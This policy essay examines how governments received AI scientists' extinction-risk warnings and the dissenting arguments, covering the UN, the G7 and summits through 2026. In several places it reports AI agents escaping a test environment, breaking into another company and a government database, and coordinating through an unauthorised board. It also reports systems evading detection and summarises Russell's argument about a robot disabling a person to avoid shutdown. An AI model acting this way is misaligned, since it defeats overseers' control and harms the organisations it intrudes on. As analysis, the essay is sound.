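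Lee used Hinton's image in the Council chamber but drew a different conclusion. He said it was neither possible nor realistic to reverse technological progress "like the Luddites", and he wanted countries to compete for national interest while cooperating on common norms. He warned about AI escaping human control, but the results he listed were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which people can cause with AI that is working as intended.

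There is little sign that the Nobel Prize made Lee choose Hinton. Lee called him "Professor", and in *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, the UN press office explained that people sometimes call him the "Godfather of AI", a nickname he had before the prize. South Korea had given the Council much the same warning in December 2024, ten weeks after the Nobel announcement, but the famous person it named in that speech was Henry Kissinger.

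### Hinton before and after October 2024

Hinton had access to governments before he won the Nobel. British officials had cited his concern before the Bletchley summit. In May 2024 he told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had advised them to consider a universal basic income.

The prize gave him a new audience. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in Stockholm that December, he warned about AI-enabled surveillance and weapons and, in the longer term, about digital beings more intelligent than people.

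In July 2025 Hinton spoke at an opening session of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which China's premier, Li Qiang, also addressed. Hinton argued that governments would not cooperate on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they use these against each other. But he thought no government wanted AI to take over, just as neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had wanted a nuclear war. He proposed that countries set up a network of institutes to study how to train AI systems not to want power over people. He suggested that a country could share those methods without revealing how to make its AI more intelligent.

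Two months later China's vice-minister for foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu, described his country's work on AI to the Security Council. According to the UN transcript, he mentioned the Shanghai conference, an action plan and a Chinese proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation, but not Hinton or the network of institutes. Ma did say that AI must remain under human control, but China had held this position since at least July 2023, when its ambassador told the Council that humanity must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and that the technology should not run away "like a wild horse". Hinton's visit clearly gave him access, but the Council's records contain no sign that it changed Chinese policy.

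In November 2026, two years after his Nobel, he was on the programme of the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin. This was more notable because it put him before the heads of most European governments at once.

Most of the official posts went to people other than Hinton, and Bengio has held more of them than he has, despite not having a Nobel. Since Hinton won his, LeCun and Bengio have briefed the Security Council and Bengio has joined the UN Scientific Panel. Hinton has done neither. He is in his late seventies and may not have wanted a job that involved running meetings and editing drafts.

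#### Too many changes at once

Hinton's Nobel in October 2024 may not explain everything that happened to him afterward, because governments soon had other reasons to invite an AI scientist. Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November, and OpenAI announced o3 in December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. By the time of the Dublin meeting, OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems.

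The numbers are also tiny. Hinton has no mentions in the Council's July 2023 records and one in its September 2025 records. That mention might not have occurred if the speaker had chosen a different metaphor.

Comparing Hinton with other scientists gives limited evidence of the prize's effect. Bengio had no Nobel, but governments also consulted him more often as the same political and technical changes took place. Hopfield shared Hinton's prize, had signed the pause letter in 2023, and called recent advances in AI "very unnerving" on the day of the announcement, yet no state named him in the Council the following September. A Nobel was apparently neither necessary for a diplomatic role nor enough to secure one. Hopfield is an imperfect comparison, however, because he was 91 when he won and had not spent the previous year giving interviews about extinction. Demis Hassabis, who won a share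 of the chemistry prize that week, is even less useful as a comparison because governments already had reason to consult him as the head of Google DeepMind.

### The open letters of 2025

Campaigners also used laureates in groups. On 22 September 2025, two days before the Council's debate, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. Its signatories wanted governments to agree on international limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Ten Nobel laureates were among the first to sign. Besides Hinton, they included Jennifer Doudna, who won for gene editing, the physicist Giorgio Parisi, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had forecast only modest economic gains from AI over the next decade, so evidently not every signatory expected superintelligence soon.

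In the Council that week, Bengio presented the call as the work of 200 experts, "including former heads of state and Nobel laureates". None of the 26 states that spoke that day mentioned it. Many wanted human control over weapons, which overlaps with some possible red lines, but governments had been discussing such control for more than a decade. Ministers also had only two days to change their speeches.

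More than a year later, governments have made little progress. The New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026 did not adopt the idea, and the Global Dialogue in July was not meant to negotiate agreements. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, states had not agreed on any general set of red lines.

The Future of Life Institute published the other letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names.

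This was a bolder request than the red lines, and no government has adopted it. The condition about consensus is also hard to apply while eminent scientists disagree. If governments waited for the 2018 Turing Award winners to agree with each other, the prohibition could last for decades. Supporters would call that reasonable for a technology that might be impossible to recall, but a government that expects large benefits would see it as an indefinite ban.

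The campaigners did better at obtaining posts. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Panel's members elected Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs. Both had backed the call for red lines. Ressa's 2021 prize, for defending freedom of expression, gave the panel a kind of authority that a computing award could not. But a Canadian and a Filipino also satisfied the rule on developed and developing countries, and Bengio had more than two years' experience of leading a similar report. The members may have valued the prizes, the experience or simply the pair's ability to explain the work to journalists.

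### Does a prize for past work say anything about the future?

An obvious objection to this deference is that a prize rewards a discovery, while the extinction-risk claim is a prediction, and Hinton has made mistaken predictions before. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists nearly a decade later. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

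Fame may even be a bad sign in a forecaster. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared thousands of predictions by experts about politics and economics with what happened, and found that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate. The predictions were not about technology, so the result may not apply to AI scientists, but it gives diplomats a reason to ask for a forecaster's record as well as a list of awards.

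The prizewinners correctly predicted that neural networks would work, and kept working on them for decades while most of the field thought the approach would fail. This is a serious point in their favour, but LeCun made the same prediction and was right for the same reasons, so a government can't use it to decide which of them to believe now. Other scientists also spent decades on unpopular ideas, but their ideas never worked and they did not win prizes.

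Part of Bengio's warning was about the present. When he told the Council that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people", he was describing the state of his own field. An inventor of the technology is well placed to judge that, and a minister can check the claim with other specialists. His estimate that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five or ten years deserves less deference, and he presented it cautiously, saying that he had no crystal ball and that progress had surprised experts, including him.

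Bengio also argued that governments should plan for loss-of-control scenarios "even if their probability is small". This argument depends less on his skill as a forecaster, since a government can prepare for a disaster it doesn't expect. But how much it should spend or prohibit still depends on the probability, and winning either prize doesn't make a scientist better at estimating that.

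## Recorded disputes: dissenting scientists and governments that called the warnings alarmist

A government can't use prizes to decide which scientist to believe, so it has to look at their arguments. The best-known critics of the extinction-risk claim are LeCun; Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team; and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who both worked on Bengio's report. Their reasons differ, so a good answer to one may not address the others' arguments.

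### LeCun on reasoning

In December 2024 LeCun told the Security Council that current AI systems "cannot really reason or plan". He had been giving two arguments for this in lectures. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with this probability:

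*(1 − e)ⁿ*

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. LeCun also argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, which small children learn mainly by looking and touching.

The argument about errors fails if a model can notice and correct its mistakes. By the time LeCun spoke, OpenAI had released a model trained to work through problems in steps and do this. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face a year later needed to plan to break out of a test environment and into another company, and they coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center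 on International Cooperation.

By 2026, LeCun's statement was therefore wrong as a description of AI, and it was arguably out of date when he made it. His point about the physical world is separate, because neither a proof nor a cyberattack requires much knowledge of how objects behave.

### LeCun on control

LeCun also told the Council that superintelligent systems would still do what people told them. This does not depend on the weaknesses of the models of 2024, so their progress does not refute it. His argument, which he has developed since at least 2019, has four premises:

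1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans have one because they evolved as a social species, and nobody has to build it into a machine.
2. Future systems will choose their actions by searching for those that best meet objectives written by engineers.
3. Engineers can add guardrails that the search is unable to violate.
4. They will build these systems gradually and correct faults while the systems are still weak, much as they made jet engines reliable.

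Russell attacked the first premise in an October 2019 Facebook exchange with LeCun, which Bengio also joined. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 and there is a chance *p* that a person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it first disables the person. It does better by disabling the person whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no survival instinct or interest in power.

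LeCun replied that only a foolish designer would build such a robot, and that a sensible one would add a penalty for harming people. With a penalty *c*, the robot disables the person only if *p* is greater than *c*, so LeCun is right that a large penalty solves the problem for this robot. Russell worries that designers have to foresee every harmful way of reaching a goal, and that a more capable machine will find ways they missed, such as locking the door so that nobody can reach the switch. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to let people stop them.

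By this point the two men disagree mainly about whether engineers can write objectives and guardrails without dangerous gaps, and less about whether machines must want power.

Bengio also objected in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that even if somebody finds a safe design, others may build an unsafe one for profit or military advantage. LeCun's third premise is about a kind of system he wants to develop, while the leading companies sell systems based on language models. LeCun himself has criticised those models as hard to control, since training only makes bad answers less likely. The July 2026 incident fits that criticism well, but it weakens his reassurance to governments, which have to deal with the systems companies actually build.

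Scientists still disagree about whether future systems will stay under control. LeCun's case would be much stronger if his company built a capable planning system and outsiders tried hard but failed to make it cross its guardrails.

### Ng on vague dangers and large companies

In 2015 Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison assumed that the danger was remote, and it has aged badly. He made a better argument in 2023, in his newsletter *The Batch* and in interviews. He had asked people how AI could wipe out humanity, and their vague answers amounted to little more than saying it could happen. He said that nobody can prove it couldn't, but that this is true of many imaginary dangers. He also thought that models were becoming easier to steer, and that large companies that would rather not compete with free, open models stood to benefit from legislators'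 fear. He concluded that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical devices, rather than the general technology.

Hinton answered that October by pointing to his own departure from Google, which doesn't fit well with the claim that big companies invented the threat. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the warnings are insincere, but it doesn't answer Ng's point about competition, because a licensing law could protect large companies even if everyone who campaigned for it was honest. Ng's point matters more now that Bengio has asked the Security Council for licensing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Supporters could reduce the problem by limiting licensing to models that small companies already can't afford to train.

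Ng's complaint about vagueness has lost some force. In September 2026 Bengio told the Council about systems that had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A loss of control would involve these steps, but they are still a long way from extinction, and Ng could reasonably ask what the remaining steps are.

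He also described trying and failing to get GPT-4 to help him kill everyone. That tested misuse by one person on one early model, so it could not show what a later model might do when nobody had asked it to cause harm.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published the most developed dissenting case, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects.

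Inventing a method is faster than building useful products with it, and both are faster than getting organisations to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to rearrange their buildings around electric motors. AI will also spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives societies time to adapt. Power, meaning the ability to change the world, is what threatens people, and intelligence alone does not give a system power. Someone has to give it access to money, machines or networks. Businesses will not hand important work to a system that has failed at less important work. If a system misbehaves, its operators can control it in many ways besides training, including monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs.

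The two authors conclude that governments should make society more resilient to accidents and attacks, and should not try to restrict who can have powerful models.

Bengio disputes the premise about cautious businesses. He thinks competition pushes companies to take risks with safety, and that they may use AI to speed up AI research in their own laboratories, where slow adoption by others offers no protection. The July incident supports him, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Ng's preference for regulating uses has the same weakness, since a rule about medical devices does not apply to a test.

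But the incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The UN Scientific Panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, so ordinary controls might have been enough. Yet one of the world's leading AI companies did not use them properly, though it had every reason to. The safety of "normal technology" therefore depends on how consistently companies take such precautions. On the day the Council met that September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

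Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no record of similar extinctions to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate a figure. Hinton was giving an educated opinion when he told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. This criticism is sound, but it applies equally to an estimate near zero.

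The two sides disagree less on policy than their rhetoric suggests. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, and the Princeton paper also calls for better reporting of failures. They still disagree mainly over licences and restrictions on open models.

Li and Choi don't belong on the list of dissenters, because devoting a short speech to access is not the same as denying that AI could escape human control. In her September 2025 briefing, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Choi argued that the field had put too much of its money into ever larger models. She asked for systems that learn from less data, shared public computing power and exchanges between researchers. Her doubts about size resemble LeCun's, but she used them to argue for wider access.

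### The United States before and after 2025

The United States is the clearest case of a government that supported the scientists' warnings and then rejected them.

| Date | What the United States did | Reason its officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Signed the Bletchley Declaration and backed Bengio's report | AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm |
| February 2025 | Declined to sign the Paris statement | Heavy regulation would hurt a growing industry |
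| September 2025 | Rejected centralised international control | It would stifle innovation and could serve tyranny |
| February 2026 | Did not back the second full International AI Safety Report | None published with the report |
| February 2026 | Voted against the UN Scientific Panel's members | The UN was exceeding its mandate |
| September 2026 | Opposed any drift towards global governance | Fast progress is no reason to pause |

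Donald Trump returned to office between the dates of the first two rows. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, lists several possible reasons why governments more widely lost interest, including elections, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI. In the United States, the election probably mattered most. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

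In the Council in September 2025, Kratsios dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" and listed them with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as dangers to progress, according to the United Nations summary. He treated the scientists' warning as the view of a political camp rather than as a prediction, and did not say what they had got wrong.

He also warned that overregulation could help people use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reports that the United States, under Biden, had warned the Council in July 2023 against using AI to censor or repress people. By 2025, the US government also suspected people who wanted to regulate AI of oppression.

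#### The argument in New Delhi

Kratsios (2026) made the fullest American case at the New Delhi summit, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that policy focused on safety and "speculative risks" inhibits competition, "entrenches incumbents" and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He said fear had held back nuclear power for decades and could do the same to AI. He wanted each country to govern AI for itself, with rules for particular uses and sectors.

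The point about incumbents and the preference for regulating uses are both essentially Ng's. The comparison with nuclear power supports Kratsios less than it seems to, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear energy. A government that wants AI to flourish therefore has its own reasons to prevent a serious accident.

When Kratsios complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", its first full session was almost five months away and states had held little more than a launch event. The UN's panel of scientists had not yet met either, so he could hardly have been reacting to its findings.

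He supported some regulation, saying that public trust required rules to protect children, workers and intellectual property. Much of the speech promoted a programme to export American chips, models and data centres, with new financing for poorer countries. A government that hopes to supply the world's AI has an obvious interest in how freely other countries can buy it.

#### The vote on the panel

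That same month, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members of the UN Scientific Panel, whom the General Assembly could otherwise have appointed by consensus. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote.

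The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her argument did not involve extinction, and she would presumably have made the same objection if the panel's members had been optimistic about AI.

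The objection about regulation was weak, because the panel can only assess evidence. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had already called it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into regulation, which he said would stay with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Washington's worry makes more sense if it was about how governments might later use the panel's findings. The IPCC has no power over anyone either, but governments have built treaties on its findings.

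Other states had reservations but still supported the panel. Britain's representative said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence and rigour, and asked its members to publish how they would handle evidence and disagreement. The vote is therefore better evidence of how isolated the United States was than of how much other governments trusted the scientists.

#### Later in 2026

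In September, Kratsios faced a harder audience at the Council, which had invited Bengio and three company heads. All four thought that AI's rapid development brought risks and regulatory challenges, 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Kratsios told the meeting that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and he did not change his position on global governance.

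American policy did shift on a narrower point. The Center on International Cooperation describes a limited deal between the United States and China on AI incidents as one of the developments around that week's meetings. The deal suggests that the US government did not regard loss of control purely as an ideological fixation. It was also bilateral and outside the UN, so it did not contradict what Kratsios had said about global governance.

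Bengio had asked for international reporting of incidents, but so had Sam Altman of OpenAI at the same meeting, and there had been alarming incidents all summer. Whittlestone had suggested earlier that an AI incident might revive governments' interest in safety, and advised people to have proposals ready. The sequence fits that suggestion and Kingdon's theory better than it fits the idea that Bengio's arguments eventually proved persuasive.

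In November many more governments joined the United States in opposition. A General Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The European Union also objected, but this does not mean that it had adopted the American view of the risks. It had welcomed the scientific panel in February, and a government can believe Bengio's warnings and still object to a particular resolution about how UN bodies should divide up the discussion.

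### Governments with other priorities

Many developing countries give the extinction-risk claim less weight but do not dispute it. At the September 2025 debate, Algeria's foreign minister told the Council that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of the world's capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that Africans had suffered after every critical invention, including gunpowder.

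These speakers had reason to order their priorities this way. A country without reliable internet access is already losing out from AI, whereas loss of control is uncertain and would probably begin in a laboratory abroad, where such a country can do little alone to prevent it. But unlike the US government, Sierra Leone and Panama concluded that they needed more international rules. Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few powerful countries and companies could do.

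In his own briefing that day, Bengio described three risks, beginning with the concentration of power and ending with loss of control. A minister from a poorer country could agree with the first third of his speech and have no opinion on the rest. Kratsios appealed to the same audience in New Delhi, saying that a focus on safety would isolate developing countries. He had little success at the UN that month. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on the panel.

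China speaks of AI's dangers more freely than the United States does, and in 2023 it compared AI to a wild horse. It combines these warnings with a demand for development. In a September 2025 speech, its vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN, asked for a "nondiscriminatory environment for technological development" and opposed protectionism. Ma did not name the American controls on chip exports, but they are the most obvious target. A year later China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should give equal weight to development and security, according to 尚 and 谭.

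The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This is a weaker commitment than accepting the limits that Bengio or the Beijing scientists proposed. China gives up little by supporting the UN while the United States blocks strong rules, and it wins goodwill among developing countries. China may also be sincerely worried. Its speeches would be much the same either way, so a better test would be whether it accepted inspection of its own most advanced models.

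Russia accepted that AI was dangerous but opposed international authority over it. Its deputy ambassador told the September 2026 meeting that keeping AI under human control was the first step in reducing the risks, but that each state should decide on those controls for itself. Russia's position on international authority was close to that of the United States, which, unlike Russia, had dismissed existential risk.

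### Who listened to the dissenters?

Officials might be expected to cite LeCun or Ng if the two had turned governments against the warnings, but Kratsios named no AI scientist in New Delhi, and no state named LeCun on the first day of the September 2025 debate. The Americans used arguments that the dissenters had also made, but those arguments were common among investors and companies by then. Washington also did not need an eminent sceptic's support to hold its position in September 2026, when none of the four briefers supported it.

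The dissenters may have had more influence in California's dispute over SB 1047, a state bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. LeCun, Ng and Li opposed it, and Li feared that it would damage open models and university research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, an argument close to Ng's. He also announced that Li would help the state develop an alternative. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also lobbied against the bill, and a governor of California has reasons unrelated to science to listen to them.

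France is the most plausible route by which LeCun's views could have reached an international text. In September 2023 its government put him on a committee on generative AI co-chaired by Anne Bouverot, who later became President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. LeCun therefore had months of contact with the summit's future organiser. The summit's declaration no longer mentioned loss of control. His advice may have mattered, or France may have chosen him because it already wanted an AI industry of its own. Minutes of the committee or early drafts of the declaration might show which.

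Any influence LeCun had on France's position did not last long. In September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Council's briefing on the risks of advanced AI and said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the dangers.

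## Comparing two kinds of expert: company leaders and academics

Three months before that briefing, France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian-les-Bains. On 17 June 2026, the summit's last day, about a dozen heads of AI companies joined them for a working lunch. The participant list from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group (2026) includes states, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD, the African Development Bank and a separate group of business leaders, but no scientific body.

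The executives sat among the leaders. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, while Emmanuel Macron, the host, sat between Dario Amodei and Marc Benioff. Altman also met separately with many of the leaders. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), Kirton found only one precedent in the G7's 52 years, a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

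The science academies of the G7 countries reached the same leaders in writing. In May they gave Macron three joint statements, which officials then forwarded to the other governments, according to the Royal Society of Canada (2026).

### Guest lists and seats

The table compares the two groups' access at Bletchley, Seoul and Évian with the make-up of the UN Scientific Panel. The summit figures are counts from the UK government's list of organisations at Bletchley and its list for the next summit, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

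| Meeting or body | Academic and civil society | Companies and industry | Contact with heads of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 46 organisations | 40 organisations | Ten companies joined a session with leaders on testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 9 organisations | 18 organisations | Selected industry leaders joined the leaders' session |
| G7 at Évian, June 2026 | None | 11 or 12 company heads | Company heads ate with the leaders |
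| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | 29 members from universities and public research | 7 members | The panel reports to a UN meeting of states |

The categories are rough. British officials counted the Technology Innovation Institute, an AI developer in the United Arab Emirates, as academia or civil society at Bletchley and as industry at Seoul. Only 17 of the 46 organisations at Bletchley, and two of the nine at Seoul, were universities or parts of them. The lists also leave out groups that wanted to attend. CSIS noted that most of the civil society organisations in London for the Bletchley summit were not on the guest list, so they met at the British Library instead.

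The difference between company leaders and academics is clearer in the smaller meetings inside each summit. On the second day at Bletchley, ten companies and eleven governments (counting the EU) agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, which had not yet been released, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The statement names no university or independent scientist. That same day Britain commissioned Bengio, an academic, to chair a report that would summarise research that was already public "rather than producing new material".

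Six months later, organisers invited selected industry leaders to the Seoul leaders' session to describe how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The government's programme mentions academia only for the next day's meeting of ministers, who were to draw on Bengio's interim report.

France held a conference for scientists in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, and the leaders met there on 10 and 11 February. By the end of the scientists' conference, EU governments already had a nearly final declaration. *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance*, a newsletter commentary from International Intrigue, described the main exchange at the summit as one between leaders who wanted investment and executives who wanted a sympathetic hearing on regulation. Around the time of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment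 in French AI, which fits that description. The New Delhi summit included a large public exhibition, so the number of people admitted would be a poor measure of who had access to leaders.

The rank of the American delegations shows the same preference. Trump brought his secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury to the lunch at Évian. Three weeks later, the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the UN Scientific Panel presented its report (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Trump's dislike of the UN explains some of this difference, and presidents attend G7 summits whoever else is there.

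But the UN process was much more open. Its organisers took more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, whereas the G7 lunch lasted a little over two hours and was closed to the press. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Rebecca Finlay, 2026) presented the two meetings as a choice between rules that powerful people make in private and a scientific foundation that anyone can examine. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large AI companies founded.

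### What companies can promise

Unlike professors, executives can give governments access to unreleased models and internal test results, and can commit their companies to act. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said at Bletchley that governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). But his government still needed the companies' permission to test their models. Four developers had agreed to let the British institute test models before release, but by late April 2024 three had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

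The companies made their most important promises on 21 May 2024, when 16 of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it measured the risks of its most advanced models and at what point it would consider a severe risk "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

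Four more companies later signed. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral among those without one, and records that IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Mistral's chief executive was at the G7 lunch in 2026, so the company kept its access despite breaking its promise.

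In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the other 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria for how each company identified, analysed, reduced and managed risks. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in a young field. But they also found the promises too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company can promise to stop at a threshold without giving up much if it also chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

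Even so, the Seoul commitments are better evidence of influence than most of what the academics obtained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted such frameworks before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that the commitments drew on them. The agreement therefore shares specific features with an earlier proposal. The other nine published frameworks came after Seoul, so the summit may also have changed what those companies did. The research nonprofit ARC Evals had also promoted such policies in 2023, so the idea was not purely corporate.

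Academics could only comment on the agreement. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said a voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Yi Zeng wanted companies to share what they learned from assessing risks and to make their thresholds compatible.

### What academics can offer

An academic can criticise any company, compare them all, and study harms that no company has a commercial reason to measure. Governments also find it easier to cite a professor than a company that might profit from the policy. Academics can also work in forums that include China. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that the G7's arrangements with AI companies exclude China, whereas China takes part in both Bengio's report and the UN Scientific Panel.

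Academics are at a disadvantage because they rely mostly on what companies choose to tell them. Neither Bengio's team nor the UN panel could require a company to share test results or promise a government that any model would be safer.

The two groups also used their access in nearly the opposite way from what their interests would suggest. The executives told the G7 leaders what institutions to build, while the UN panel's co-chairs, who had fewer commercial interests, declined two weeks later to make any policy recommendations. This may have protected the panel's credibility, but it meant that a leader who wanted a ready proposal that summer could get one more easily from Altman.

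### Four people who do not fit neatly

Hassabis is both a Nobel laureate and the head of a leading AI developer, so either could explain his seat beside Trump. The guest list suggests that the reason was his post, since Altman and Amodei had equally good seats without a Nobel, and Hinton, who has one, was not there. Hassabis told the leaders that people would look back on this period as "the foothills of the singularity", and asked for a standards body led by the United States. His Nobel makes the prediction sound more authoritative, but the standards body would affect Google's business.

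LeCun's employer, Meta, stood to gain from the rules he requested at the Security Council in 2024. That is a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't refute them, because he had made similar arguments about control for years and had professional reasons to believe them. By the time of the G7 lunch, he had left to start his own company. Meta was represented by Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, who has no comparable scientific record, and news reports did not name LeCun among the guests. The invitation apparently depended on control of a large company's models.

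Jack Clark addressed the Security Council alongside Zeng in 2023. Nobody created Zeng's working group, but the testing that Clark wanted went ahead, and Anthropic signed an agreement with the American government's testing centre in 2024. Governments had planned such work before Clark spoke, but his company could help carry it out. In July 2026 Clark joined the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia, Singapore and several other countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

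Bengio has no commercial model to sell, but he does have an interest in the outcome. If governments accept that the agents companies are building are dangerous, the research at his nonprofit, LawZero, becomes more important and its donors have more reason to support it. This interest is much smaller than that of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Bengio gave his warnings before he founded LawZero. A government should still ask who pays for his work and what he would gain from the policy, as it should with Clark.

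### Did governments give the executives' warnings more weight?

At the G7 lunch, Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He asked for an international forum to set standards for testing and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he also wanted people and democratic institutions, not only the companies building the technology, to shape its future.

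Amodei urged the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter". He wanted them to cooperate on access to the most advanced models, on the dangers of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on a trade in chips that excluded China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Bengio and Russell had asked for a slowdown in development in the pause letter of 2023, but nobody did so in the remarks that Axios published from the lunch.

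Much of what Altman asked for already existed. Bengio's team had been publishing expert analysis of capabilities and risks since May 2024, and the UN panel was about to publish its own. Altman's new request was for a common set of tests, with the companies' cooperation and under American leadership.

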